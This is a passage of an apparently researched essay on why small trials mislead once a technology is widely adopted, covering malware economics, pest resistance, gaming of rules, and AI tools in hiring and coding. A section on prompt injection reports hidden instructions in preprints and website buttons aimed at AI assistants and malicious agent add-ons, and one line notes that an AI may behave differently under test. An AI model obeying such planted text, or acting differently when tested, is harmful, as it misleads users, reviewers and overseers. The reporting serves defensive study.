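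The German margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which would fit software that learns slowly. But the simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error, far more than a petrol station could run, and how the commercial software works is secret. The software may instead have followed a fixed rule for matching competitors, or station owners may have taken a year to trust its advice.

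Assad and colleagues also had no list of which German stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, by how much, and how fast it reacted to competitors. Because stations that choose new software may differ from the rest, the researchers based their estimates on adoption across each station's brand, which is less likely to reflect local conditions. Misclassified stations would probably blur the differences between markets, so they are unlikely to explain why margins rose only where both competitors seem to have adopted. Without random assignment of the software, it is harder to rule out local changes that led both stations to adopt and also raised their margins.

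## Records of attackers who wait for wide adoption

People who write malicious software, or malware, do much of their work before they reach a single victim. They have to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, and arrange a way to turn access into money. An attack therefore pays only if

installed base × success rate × gain per victim > fixed cost.

Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to prepare, works on 1% of users and earns $10 from each victim. Each user is worth 10 cents to the attacker on average, so the attack breaks even at 500,000 users.

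| Installed base | Expected takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (pilot) | $500 | −$49,500 |
| 500,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 50 million | $5 million | $4.95 million |

A pilot with 5,000 users is too small to attract attackers who want money. It will probably see no attacks whether or not the system is secure, so their absence is weak evidence of security. The risk to each user jumps once the installed base is large enough to make attacks profitable. After a pilot with no attacks, the rule of three would put the risk below 3/5,000, or 0.06% per user, but that limit doesn't apply to full deployment because the rule assumes that the risk stays the same as more people join.

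Even someone who already has a working attack may prefer to wait. Using it on the pilot would earn $500 and show the developers what to fix, while saving it for the full release could earn $5 million. Waiting is risky, though, because the developers might fix the flaw anyway.

The threshold applies only to attackers who want a little money from each of many people. A foreign spy might attack a trial on its first day if one of its 5,000 users is a defence minister.

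### Why most possible attacks never happen

The formula assumes that reaching one more user costs nothing. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked raises its cost only slightly, as with an email sent to millions. Most kinds of attack are not scalable, because they take some work on each target. If that work costs c per user, the condition becomes

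installed base × (success rate × gain per victim − c) > fixed cost.

If c is larger than the expected gain from one user, the bracket is negative and no installed base is big enough to make the attack profitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open its owner's bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. The paper uses this to explain why most internet users seem to get through a year unharmed despite careless habits.

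Attackers who can't target everyone have to pick good targets, which is also hard. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible sign about 500 times as common among good targets as among others. Wider adoption of a product makes this easier, because an attacker who emails strangers about a product hardly anyone uses wastes nearly every message.

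The gains are often small too. Herley cites a market in which criminals bought infected computers in rich countries by the thousand, for 10 to 18 cents each. At those prices, the $50,000 attack with a 1% success rate would need an installed base of roughly 28 to 50 million to break even. Stolen bank passwords are worth more, but banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

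With cheaper labour, some attacks that lose money at any scale would become profitable at a fairly low level of adoption. Suppose a carefully researched email costs $5 to write, works 5% of the time and earns $50 when it works. The attacker loses an average of $2.50 per email. If an AI system cuts the cost of research and writing to 50 cents, the attacker makes an average of $2 per email and recovers a $50,000 fixed cost after 25,000 emails.

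net.wars' *The Sutton effect* describes research by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas on the early impact of "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software from plain descriptions. They found that it had barely affected the cybercrime business. Criminals had already automated much of their simpler work.

### Macs and the one-sixth threshold

For years, criminals wrote malware mainly for Windows and mostly left Apple's Mac computers alone. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that would change. The calculation appears in an April 2012 Forbes article by Andy Greenberg, which MacSurfer carried. O'Donnell assumed that every Windows user runs antivirus software that stops 80% of new malware, that no Mac user runs any, and that all computers are equally valuable. If Macs have a share m of the market, an attacker does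 equally well from either system when

(1 − 0.8) × (1 − m) = m.

This gives m = 1/6, so Macs should have been safe until they reached about 17% of the market.

In April 2012 a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs, when their market share was around 11%. O'Donnell attributed this to antivirus software being better than he had assumed, which made Windows a less attractive target. If antivirus software detects 93% of attacks, the market share at which Macs become worth attacking falls to 6.5%. At 99.7%, the best detection rate in a test from that year, it falls to 0.3%.

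So the model gives thresholds from 0.3% to 17%, depending on a number that nobody could have known precisely in advance. It supports the idea that attackers compare markets, but Apple could not have used it to predict when they would arrive. It also omits the cost of switching to Macs. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware but had to build their own tools for Macs, which kept the number of attacks low. However, ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) cites two people who claimed privately that an underground market in Mac malware already existed. The same column supports O'Donnell's assumption about unprotected Macs, since most of the security specialists its editor asked didn't run antivirus software on their Macs.

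Flashback depended on a flaw in Java, a widely used software platform, as well as on the Mac's market share. Apple left the flaw open for 48 days after Oracle, Java's maker, released a fix. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, counted a steady rise in malicious programs for Macs, from almost none in 2003 to about 250 by April 2012, which is more gradual than a threshold would suggest.

Macs were vulnerable for years before many criminals targeted them. In 2007, a public project called the Month of Apple Bugs showed that Apple's software was full of exploitable flaws, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site. Criminals took little notice until 2011, when fake antivirus programs for Macs began to spread. By then, Apple's worldwide share had passed 5%.

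### One flaw on nearly every computer

A larger installed base can also help an attack spread by itself. A worm is malware that uses each infected computer to infect others. If an infected computer tries 20 random addresses before its owner cleans it, and a share s of computers have the flaw the worm needs, it infects 20 × s others on average. The worm dies out if s is below 5% and can spread widely if s is higher. In a pilot covering 1% of computers, an infected computer would infect 0.2 others on average, compared with almost 19 at 94% coverage.

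In 2002, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems and similar software sold in the United States. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that such a software monoculture, in which nearly all computers share the same flaws, is prone to cascade failure, where each victim becomes an attacker. Backup computers do not help if the same worm can infect them. They saw diversity as the main defence, much as farmers plant several crops so that one disease cannot destroy everything.

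In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that airlines standardise their aircraft because maintaining many types is expensive, even though a single design fault could then ground the whole fleet. Companies with several operating systems would similarly have to write and maintain their own programs for each one.

Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, criticized it more sharply in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), naming three flaws in its argument.

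- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%.
- Diversity has a cost. One system that experts have secured may be safer than two that less skilled staff look after.
- Two or three systems provide very little diversity. A potato crop gets its protection from hundreds of varieties.

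The worm example bears out the last point. If two operating systems each had half the market, a worm for either would still infect 10 others per computer. It would take more than 20 equally popular systems to stop it from spreading, although with two it could reach at most half of all computers. Schneier's first point seems the most damaging, because it means that market share exaggerates the number of people an attacker can reach. The installed base in the formula is an upper limit, and the success rate may be well below what a laboratory test on one standard computer would suggest. (Many users of one model may also make the same mistakes without any attacker, which is a separate problem.)

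### Insects and bacteria

Wide use can produce an adversary even when nobody decides to attack. Bt crops are genetically engineered to make proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that kill certain insects. A few insects carry mutations that help them survive these proteins, though the mutations are often a slight disadvantage on ordinary plants.

This invented example shows why the share of land under Bt crops matters. On Bt plants, 10% of susceptible insects and 50% of resistant ones survive. On ordinary plants, all susceptible insects and 90% of resistant ones survive. The insects move freely between fields, and for simplicity each inherits its resistance or susceptibility from one parent.

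| Share of Bt crops | Susceptible insects that survive | Resistant insects that survive | Effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.1% | 89.6% | becomes rarer |
| 20% | 82% | 82% | stays the same |
| 50% | 55% | 70% | from 0.1% to 10% of insects in about 20 generations |
| 100% | 10% | 50% | from 0.1% to 10% of insects in about 3 generations |

A field trial on 1% of the land would show that the crop worked and that resistance was declining. Both findings would be correct, and a longer trial on the same land would only confirm them.

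Something similar has happened in real crops. Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023) report in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* that cases of resistance serious enough to weaken pest control rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020. Those 26 cases involved 11 pest species in seven countries, according to *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*.

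Guan and colleagues tracked the cotton bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat many crops, across northern China for 15 years. The frequency of one resistance mutation rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016. It was still 10% in 2020, although they had expected it to keep rising quickly. Farmers cut their cotton planting by 78% between 2010 and 2019, mainly because cotton had become less profitable. Cotton was the only Bt crop in the region, so the effective refuge, the share of the moth's food plants without the toxin, grew from an average of 66% in 2007–2015 to 85% in 2016–2019.

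Guan and colleagues then simulated the moth's evolution. Without any refuge, the mutation's simulated frequency passed 75% by 2007. With the actual refuges, it was 13% in 2020, close to the observed 10%. They also found that insecticide spraying had changed in the wrong direction to explain the halt. The study covered one region and had no randomised control, so other causes remain possible. However, few studies of any adversary have recorded what happened when the share treated fell as well as when it rose.

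The evidence on antibiotics is more mixed. Emons, Blanquart and Lehtinen (2025), in *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in Europe, 1998–2019*, analysed 887 combinations of bacterium, drug and country. Countries that used more of an antibiotic generally had more resistance to it, and resistance there rose faster. But only 20% of the trends were still rising at the end of the period, while 37% had been stable throughout, 21% had risen and then levelled off, and 21% were falling. Antibiotic use left much of the variation between countries unexplained.

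Widespread use therefore does not always make a drug useless, but resistance that levels off can still do a lot of damage. Emons and colleagues note that American guidelines stopped recommending ciprofloxacin and related drugs for gonorrhoea in 2007, when fewer than 15% of infections were resistant to ciprofloxacin.

### Parents who buy books

People also adapt to a rule once it starts to affect them, often without breaking any law. Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. Parents who learn of the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

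Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant sees the rule and can change those features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected changes features only if gaining acceptance costs less than 2. The Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it based on their original features.

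Suppose a school wants the children whose homes have at least 100 books. A place is worth €300 to each family and a book costs €5, so parents will buy up to 60 books. If the school publishes a 100-book requirement, every family with 40 or more books can qualify. If it raises the requirement to 160, only the families that started with at least 100 will reach it, and the school gets the pupils it wanted. But families with 100 to 159 books now have to buy more to get places the school already meant to give them.

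A small trial would have shown none of this. If the school used the rule for a random 1% of applicants, a family's extra books would have only a 1% chance of mattering, so they would be worth at most €3, less than the price of one book. At 10%, parents would buy up to 6 books, and at 100%, up to 60. The number of books could therefore predict school results very well in the trial and much less well once the school used it for everyone.

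Raising the requirement works only if the school knows roughly what books cost and what a place is worth. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for problems like this one, where the cost of a change can be split into a value for the starting point and a value for the end point. They prove that for costs in general, under standard assumptions, finding even a good approximation to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the problem as a special case of performative prediction.

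"Strategic Classification" tested its method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a model of how hard it would be for spammers to change each feature. The method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. But the spammers' reactions were simulated using the model, so the test does not show how real spammers would respond.

Keeping the rules secret helps for a while, but they leak, and people can often work them out by watching who gets accepted. Owning unread books doesn't make someone a better pupil, but some changes people make to meet the rules are real improvements. A borrower who starts paying bills on time to get a better credit score may become a better risk.

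### Documents that instruct AI assistants

AI assistants that read web pages, emails and documents sometimes mistake text in them for instructions. Security researchers call exploiting this weakness deliberately prompt injection. Its value to an attacker depends on how many readers use an assistant. A web page with 100,000 visitors reaches 10 assistants if one visitor in 10,000 uses one, and 50,000 if half of them do.

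Some of the first hidden instructions to AI systems that journalists could count were in academic papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions to review the paper favourably. The instructions were aimed at reviewers who pass their work to an AI system.

Very few reviewers need to rely on AI for this trick to be worthwhile. Suppose adding the hidden sentence takes a few minutes, worth $10, and acceptance is worth $5,000 to the author. If the sentence raises the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points when the reviewer relies on AI, it is worth $1,000 with such a reviewer. It therefore covers its cost once 1% of reviewers rely on AI, unless the author fears getting caught. The journalists found only seventeen papers, while researchers post many thousands each month, so that fear may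 be quite strong, or the journalists may have missed most of the cases.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. The companies were ordinary firms seeking recommendations, and they had hidden the prompts behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. When a user clicked, the button sent the assistant a prompt asking it to remember the company as a trusted source. The count covers attempts and does not show how many assistants changed their advice.

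Criminals targeted OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on the user's own computer, soon after it gained a huge following in late January 2026. Users can extend it with add-ons called skills, which other people publish in an online catalogue. By early February the security company Koi had examined 2,857 skills and reported that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. It attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. Once an attacker has published one malicious skill, publishing a hundred takes little more effort, so this attack was scalable in Herley's sense.

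The timing of the OpenClaw attacks fits the installed-base formula, but the count should be treated with caution. Koi sells security products, and a malicious add-on in a catalogue may have had few users or none. Researchers also look for attacks where the users are, so an unpopular platform would appear cleaner than a popular one even if both had the same proportion of malicious add-ons. The same bias affects the older counts of Mac malware. To measure the effect of popularity itself, researchers would have to audit large and small platforms equally thoroughly.

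An AI system might also behave differently in a test than in wide use, so its developers could draw the wrong conclusions from a pilot even without an outside attacker.

### How far hired testers can replace attackers

Developers can pay skilled people to attack a system before its release, a practice known as red teaming, instead of waiting for criminals to do it. The Mac's history is encouraging, since the volunteers behind the Month of Apple Bugs found serious flaws years before the Flashback malware appeared. They were not trying to make money from users, so they did not need the Mac to have a large installed base.

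It is easier to hire skilled testers than to match the number of attackers and the time they spend. Suppose a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular flaw in a day's work. Ten testers who work for 20 days have an 18% chance of finding it. A thousand attackers who each spend 10 days on a popular product will almost certainly find it.

Prize competitions can close part of this gap. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Few criminals could have attacked the agents as intensively in so short a time. But the organisers chose the scenarios and defined success, while real attackers choose whatever is profitable and can keep changing their methods for years.

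Testers also have different incentives from criminals. They usually stop once they have shown that they can get in, whereas a criminal has to make money from the access. Testers will therefore report many flaws that nobody would exploit for profit, and may overlook a dull one that would earn 10 cents from each of 50 million people, as in the example at the start. That attack would bring in $5 million. A developer could try to copy the criminal's incentive with a standing reward of the same size, open to anyone during the product's pilot, which would make the flaw as valuable then as after release. Few developers would offer so much for one flaw, though many testers would accept less because the payment is legal and certain.

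Offering a reward works for flaws that one person can demonstrate on one computer. It would not have helped the Chinese cotton growers learn how fast resistance would spread, because the speed depended on how much Bt cotton millions of farmers planted.

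## Studies of AI tools whose benefit shrinks as others adopt them

In June and July 2021, a large online job marketplace gave a writing assistant to a random half of the 480,948 people who signed up to look for freelance work. The assistant underlined mistakes in their profiles, which serve as résumés, and suggested corrections. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, compared the roughly 195,000 people whose profiles the marketplace approved. Within a month, 3.09% of those without the assistant and 3.34% of those with it had found work, a relative increase of 8%. Those with the assistant had not sent more applications or asked for different pay.

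Better writing may help because it makes a worker's real skills easier to see, or because employers treat it as a sign of ability. If employers treat it as a sign of ability, the assistant would let weaker workers imitate stronger ones, and employers would later be disappointed. Van Inwegen and colleagues favour the first explanation because employers gave hired workers with and without the assistant the same average private rating, 8.84 out of 10. But only about one in 14 hires with the assistant was an extra hire that would not have happened without it. The ratings of these extra workers would have had to be about two points lower to cause a detectable fall in the group's average, so the ratings rule out only severe disappointment.

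The trial also could not show how many of the extra hires came at other workers' expense, because everyone competed in the same market. The researchers expected this effect to be small, since newcomers compete mostly with established freelancers. The assistant only corrected what people had written, but the researchers predicted that more capable tools would probably make writing useless as a signal.

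### When a good letter stops meaning much

Suppose half of all applicants are well suited to a job. Without AI, 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others write a letter tailored to it. An employer who reads a tailored letter can infer an 80% chance that its writer is suitable. Now suppose the same share of each group uses AI to tailor their letters.

| Share using AI | Chance that a tailored letter's writer is suitable | Chance that a generic letter's writer is suitable |
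|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 17% | 71% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | – |

The first few applicants to use the tool can raise an employer's estimate of the chance that they are suitable from 20% to 80%. When everyone uses it, employers learn nothing from the letters and have to guess. As with coaching, applicants have a reason to use the tool however many others do, and their effort is wasted. But here employers also lose the ability to pick out the suitable applicants.

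The underlying idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others, because then mostly able people will do it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for such a signal in 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer, another online marketplace, between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score how closely each application addressed the job, and they measured how long each worker spent between opening the job description and applying.

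Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, workers on a job marketplace who spent longer on their applications tailored them better, and hired workers who had sent better-tailored applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of being chosen as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase in score was worth only a $15 cut, and a higher score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among applications written with the marketplace's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

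The applications' scores varied more than before, but employers had less reason to care about the differences. This was a comparison over time, though, and other things changed too, such as the share of applicants who had never won a job on the site, which rose from 71% to 84%. The timing still points to AI, since the reward for tailoring began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further when the marketplace introduced its tool in April 2023.

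Galdin and Silbert estimated who would lose by building a model of the market from data that predated ChatGPT. They then simulated the market without written applications, so that employers could judge workers only by price, reputation and a few other visible facts. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to need higher pay, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Total hiring fell by only 1.5%, and employers were about as well off as before because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

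Nobody has observed that shift in hiring. The model predicts it for a market where letters are worthless, but in 2024 employers still valued letters more than half as much as they used to. The model also leaves out new ways employers could judge applicants, such as a short paid test.

### What employers looked at instead

Employers on Freelancer did adapt. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications from the months around the launch of the AI tool, which was available only to workers on certain membership plans. After the launch, workers used it for about 17% of all applications. The link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation score and a callback strengthened by 22%.

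The tool also affected workers who avoided it. For letters written without it, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36%. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, which the marketplace could not see. But employers could not see who had used AI either, so they had reason to discount every polished letter, which is another case of interference. Experienced employers discounted tailoring more than inexperienced ones, perhaps because they remembered what applications used to look like.

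Workers who got access to the tool saw their chance of a callback rise by about 5% compared with those who did not. Cui and colleagues consider this result only suggestive, because it disappears under slightly different assumptions about how the two groups would have fared without the tool. Before the launch, workers who later got access applied for about 19 jobs in each week they were active, while the others applied for two. The 8% from 2021 and the 5% from 2023 come from different tools, marketplaces and outcomes, so the gap between them does not show that the benefit declined.

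The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project did not visibly change, nor did wages. Galdin and Silbert's model also predicts very little change in the number of hires. The large effect it predicts is on which workers are hired, and the share of projects completed doesn't measure how well the work was done. Alternatively, reputation may have replaced most of the information that letters used to provide. If so, the change hurts people without a reputation. The 2021 trial had found its benefit among such people, who were new to a marketplace.

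The evidence that tailored letters lost value after AI spread is strong. We can still only infer how much of the individual benefit remains at full adoption. A two-stage experiment across separate job markets could determine this, but none of the three studies used one.

### More applications than anyone reads

Employers on Freelancer also had more applications to read. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job drew 29 before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. They estimate that employers seriously considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63. Each application's chance of success fell by 55%, although employers filled nearly the same share of jobs.

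AI may not be the main cause of that increase. The number of applicants per job rose by about 76%, while the number of applications each one sent rose by only 23%. Easier writing could have attracted some of the new applicants, but the data don't show how many.

The same problem can arise wherever AI speeds up one step of a process and people still have to do the next. Suppose ten programmers each submit four changes a week, and their colleagues have time to check 50. If one programmer starts using AI and submits eight, the total is 44, and their colleagues can still check everything. A trial would correctly show that the programmer's output had doubled. If all ten use AI, they submit 80 changes a week, and the backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, 300 changes are waiting, or six weeks of checking. The company can let the backlog grow, check less carefully, or find another way to check.

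### From written code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from ones that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

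| Output per developer | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% |

They attribute the gap to steps that people still do themselves, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single step in which the two count equally, that would mean

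output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. (The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25.) If C rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, and the full model has several such steps in a row.

A small trial could find this bottleneck if it counted releases as well as commits, because even a developer working alone would write far more code than they could release. The bottleneck is therefore not in itself an effect of scale. A trial that counted only commits would mislead because of its choice of measure, as with the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o.

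A developer who builds an app with AI while few others do may find plenty of users, but if everyone builds more apps and people spend no more time on them, the average app gets fewer users. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps had broadly risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps attracted almost no users. These figures fit the explanation above, but they are trends over time with no control group. The new apps may instead be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

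The developer estimates could be too high, because people may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project. The researchers guarded against this by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by checking that the same method didn't show large effects for tools without AI. They mostly observed public code, so they missed much of the software that companies write for themselves.

Total output may still be growing. A 30% rise in releases is large by most standards, even though it is much smaller than 180%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% is an average that includes people who use AI little or not at all, so it doesn't contradict the much larger estimates for adopters.

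### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

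The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI, and the gain kept growing as they used it more. So the measured benefit per developer rose while adoption spread, the opposite of what happened with cover letters. Colleagues' code changes don't compete with each other the way job applications do, as long as someone can review them.

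The drawback appeared in code review, where each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company kept the review queue from growing by having people check less.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of follow-up fixes. Perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough, or the earlier human comments had prevented few serious mistakes. But both measures miss flaws that nobody has noticed, and some flaws take years to cause trouble. Programmers may also understand their product less well if they no longer read each other's work, and neither measure would show this.

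Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own past, after allowing for changes among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This removes fixed differences between people, but developers may still have used AI more in months when they had more to do. The company also bought its engineers unlimited AI tools, so most other companies would probably gain less.

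The slow rise supports a more hopeful view of the bottlenecks. He and his colleagues point out that large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganised work and trained staff. A study that ends soon after adoption may record the crowded review queue but not the later reorganisation that clears it.

### Bug reports and scientific papers

Review is harder to reorganise when anyone can submit work. The volunteers behind curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. In January 2026 their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end because worthless reports, many apparently written with AI, were taking up too much of the team's time. He said that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 had described a real flaw, compared with more than 15%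 in earlier years.

Useful reports have fallen by count, but attributing the fall to AI is a judgement, because readers can't tell from a report how it was written. Cash rewards attract careless reports even without AI. Ending the rewards may also discourage skilled people who would have found real flaws, including those who use AI well.

Scientific journals and conferences also have more papers to review and can infer less from how well they are written. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that reviewers used to treat a polished manuscript as evidence of months of work and should now mostly disregard the prose. The paper is a proposal and does not measure how much reviewers relied on polish or how well they would judge papers without it.

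AI could also do some of the reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel did, and the AI reviewers repeated one another much more often than the human reviewers did.

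AAAI-26, a large AI research conference, tried out AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't show whether the conference accepted better papers or saved its human reviewers any time.

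### Persuasion by every side

A persuasion trial usually shows people one side's message and measures how far their opinions move. If an AI-written advertisement gained a candidate three percentage points, an equally good one from the opponent could cancel the gain. Neither campaign could safely stop, because the other would then gain the three points.

Political scientists have tested this idea with arguments written by people. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed participants arguments from one side or from both. Equally strong opposing arguments tended to offset each other, while a strong argument beat a weak one. Applying this result to AI is an inference that depends on whether AI makes the two sides more equal. AI might help a campaign with little money catch up with a rich one, or the rich one might buy a better model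 and far more advertising.

Galdin and Silbert distinguish messages meant mainly to persuade, which AI weakens because everyone can send an impressive one, from messages meant to inform, which AI can improve. This distinction may matter in elections, because voters who read clearer accounts of both candidates' policies could make better choices even if the average vote didn't change. To test this, researchers could randomly assign AI or a person to write each side's message, giving four combinations, and measure what people learned as well as how they would vote.

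## Studies of many users relying on the same few models

AI tools for job applications lost value as they spread because their users were competing. Even users who don't compete can change results for a whole population when millions of them rely on the same few models. Their work may become more alike, they may all make the same mistake, and later models may learn from the text they publish. A user who sees only their own results can't observe any of this. Reliance on a few models is a monoculture, like the dominance of Windows, and can help attackers, but these effects can occur without an attack.

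### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One had no help, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then each rated six randomly chosen stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

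The researchers measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. They compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The table shows differences from the group without AI.

| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (mainly the story's potential as a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
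| Similarity to the group's other stories, out of 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The rise in similarity is about a tenth of the range of scores in the group without AI, which was only 8.1 points. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most from AI.

A laboratory study with about 100 writers per group can detect sameness if the researchers compare the stories with one another, but it is less able to measure the harm sameness does at full scale. Suppose a model leads 10% of its users to the same plot. In a contest with 1,000 writers, if 10 used the model, about one story would have that plot, and the judges might find it original. If all 1,000 used it, the judges would read about 100 such stories. Doshi and Hauser's readers saw six stories each, too few to get tired of the plots GPT-4 produces most often.

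AI may reduce variety much more when it does all the writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that Moon, Green and Kushlev found essays by people added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4. But the loss can sometimes be avoided. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with plots from ten different AI personas, and the resulting stories were as varied as those written without AI. This suggests that the loss comes partly from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier studies for testing only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users, so their average result may not apply to how people use AI elsewhere.

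### Different models, similar answers

Using different models would help only if their answers differed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

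These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they would score higher even if they expressed different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using answers from 43 of the original models. When two answers to one request expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of the pairs in the original study. The convergence seems real but much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

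Neither study compares the models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. They tried to collect human answers online but discarded them, suspecting that AI had written most of them. As more people use AI, researchers may run out of people who haven't been exposed to it to use as a comparison group.

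### Do scientists study fewer topics?

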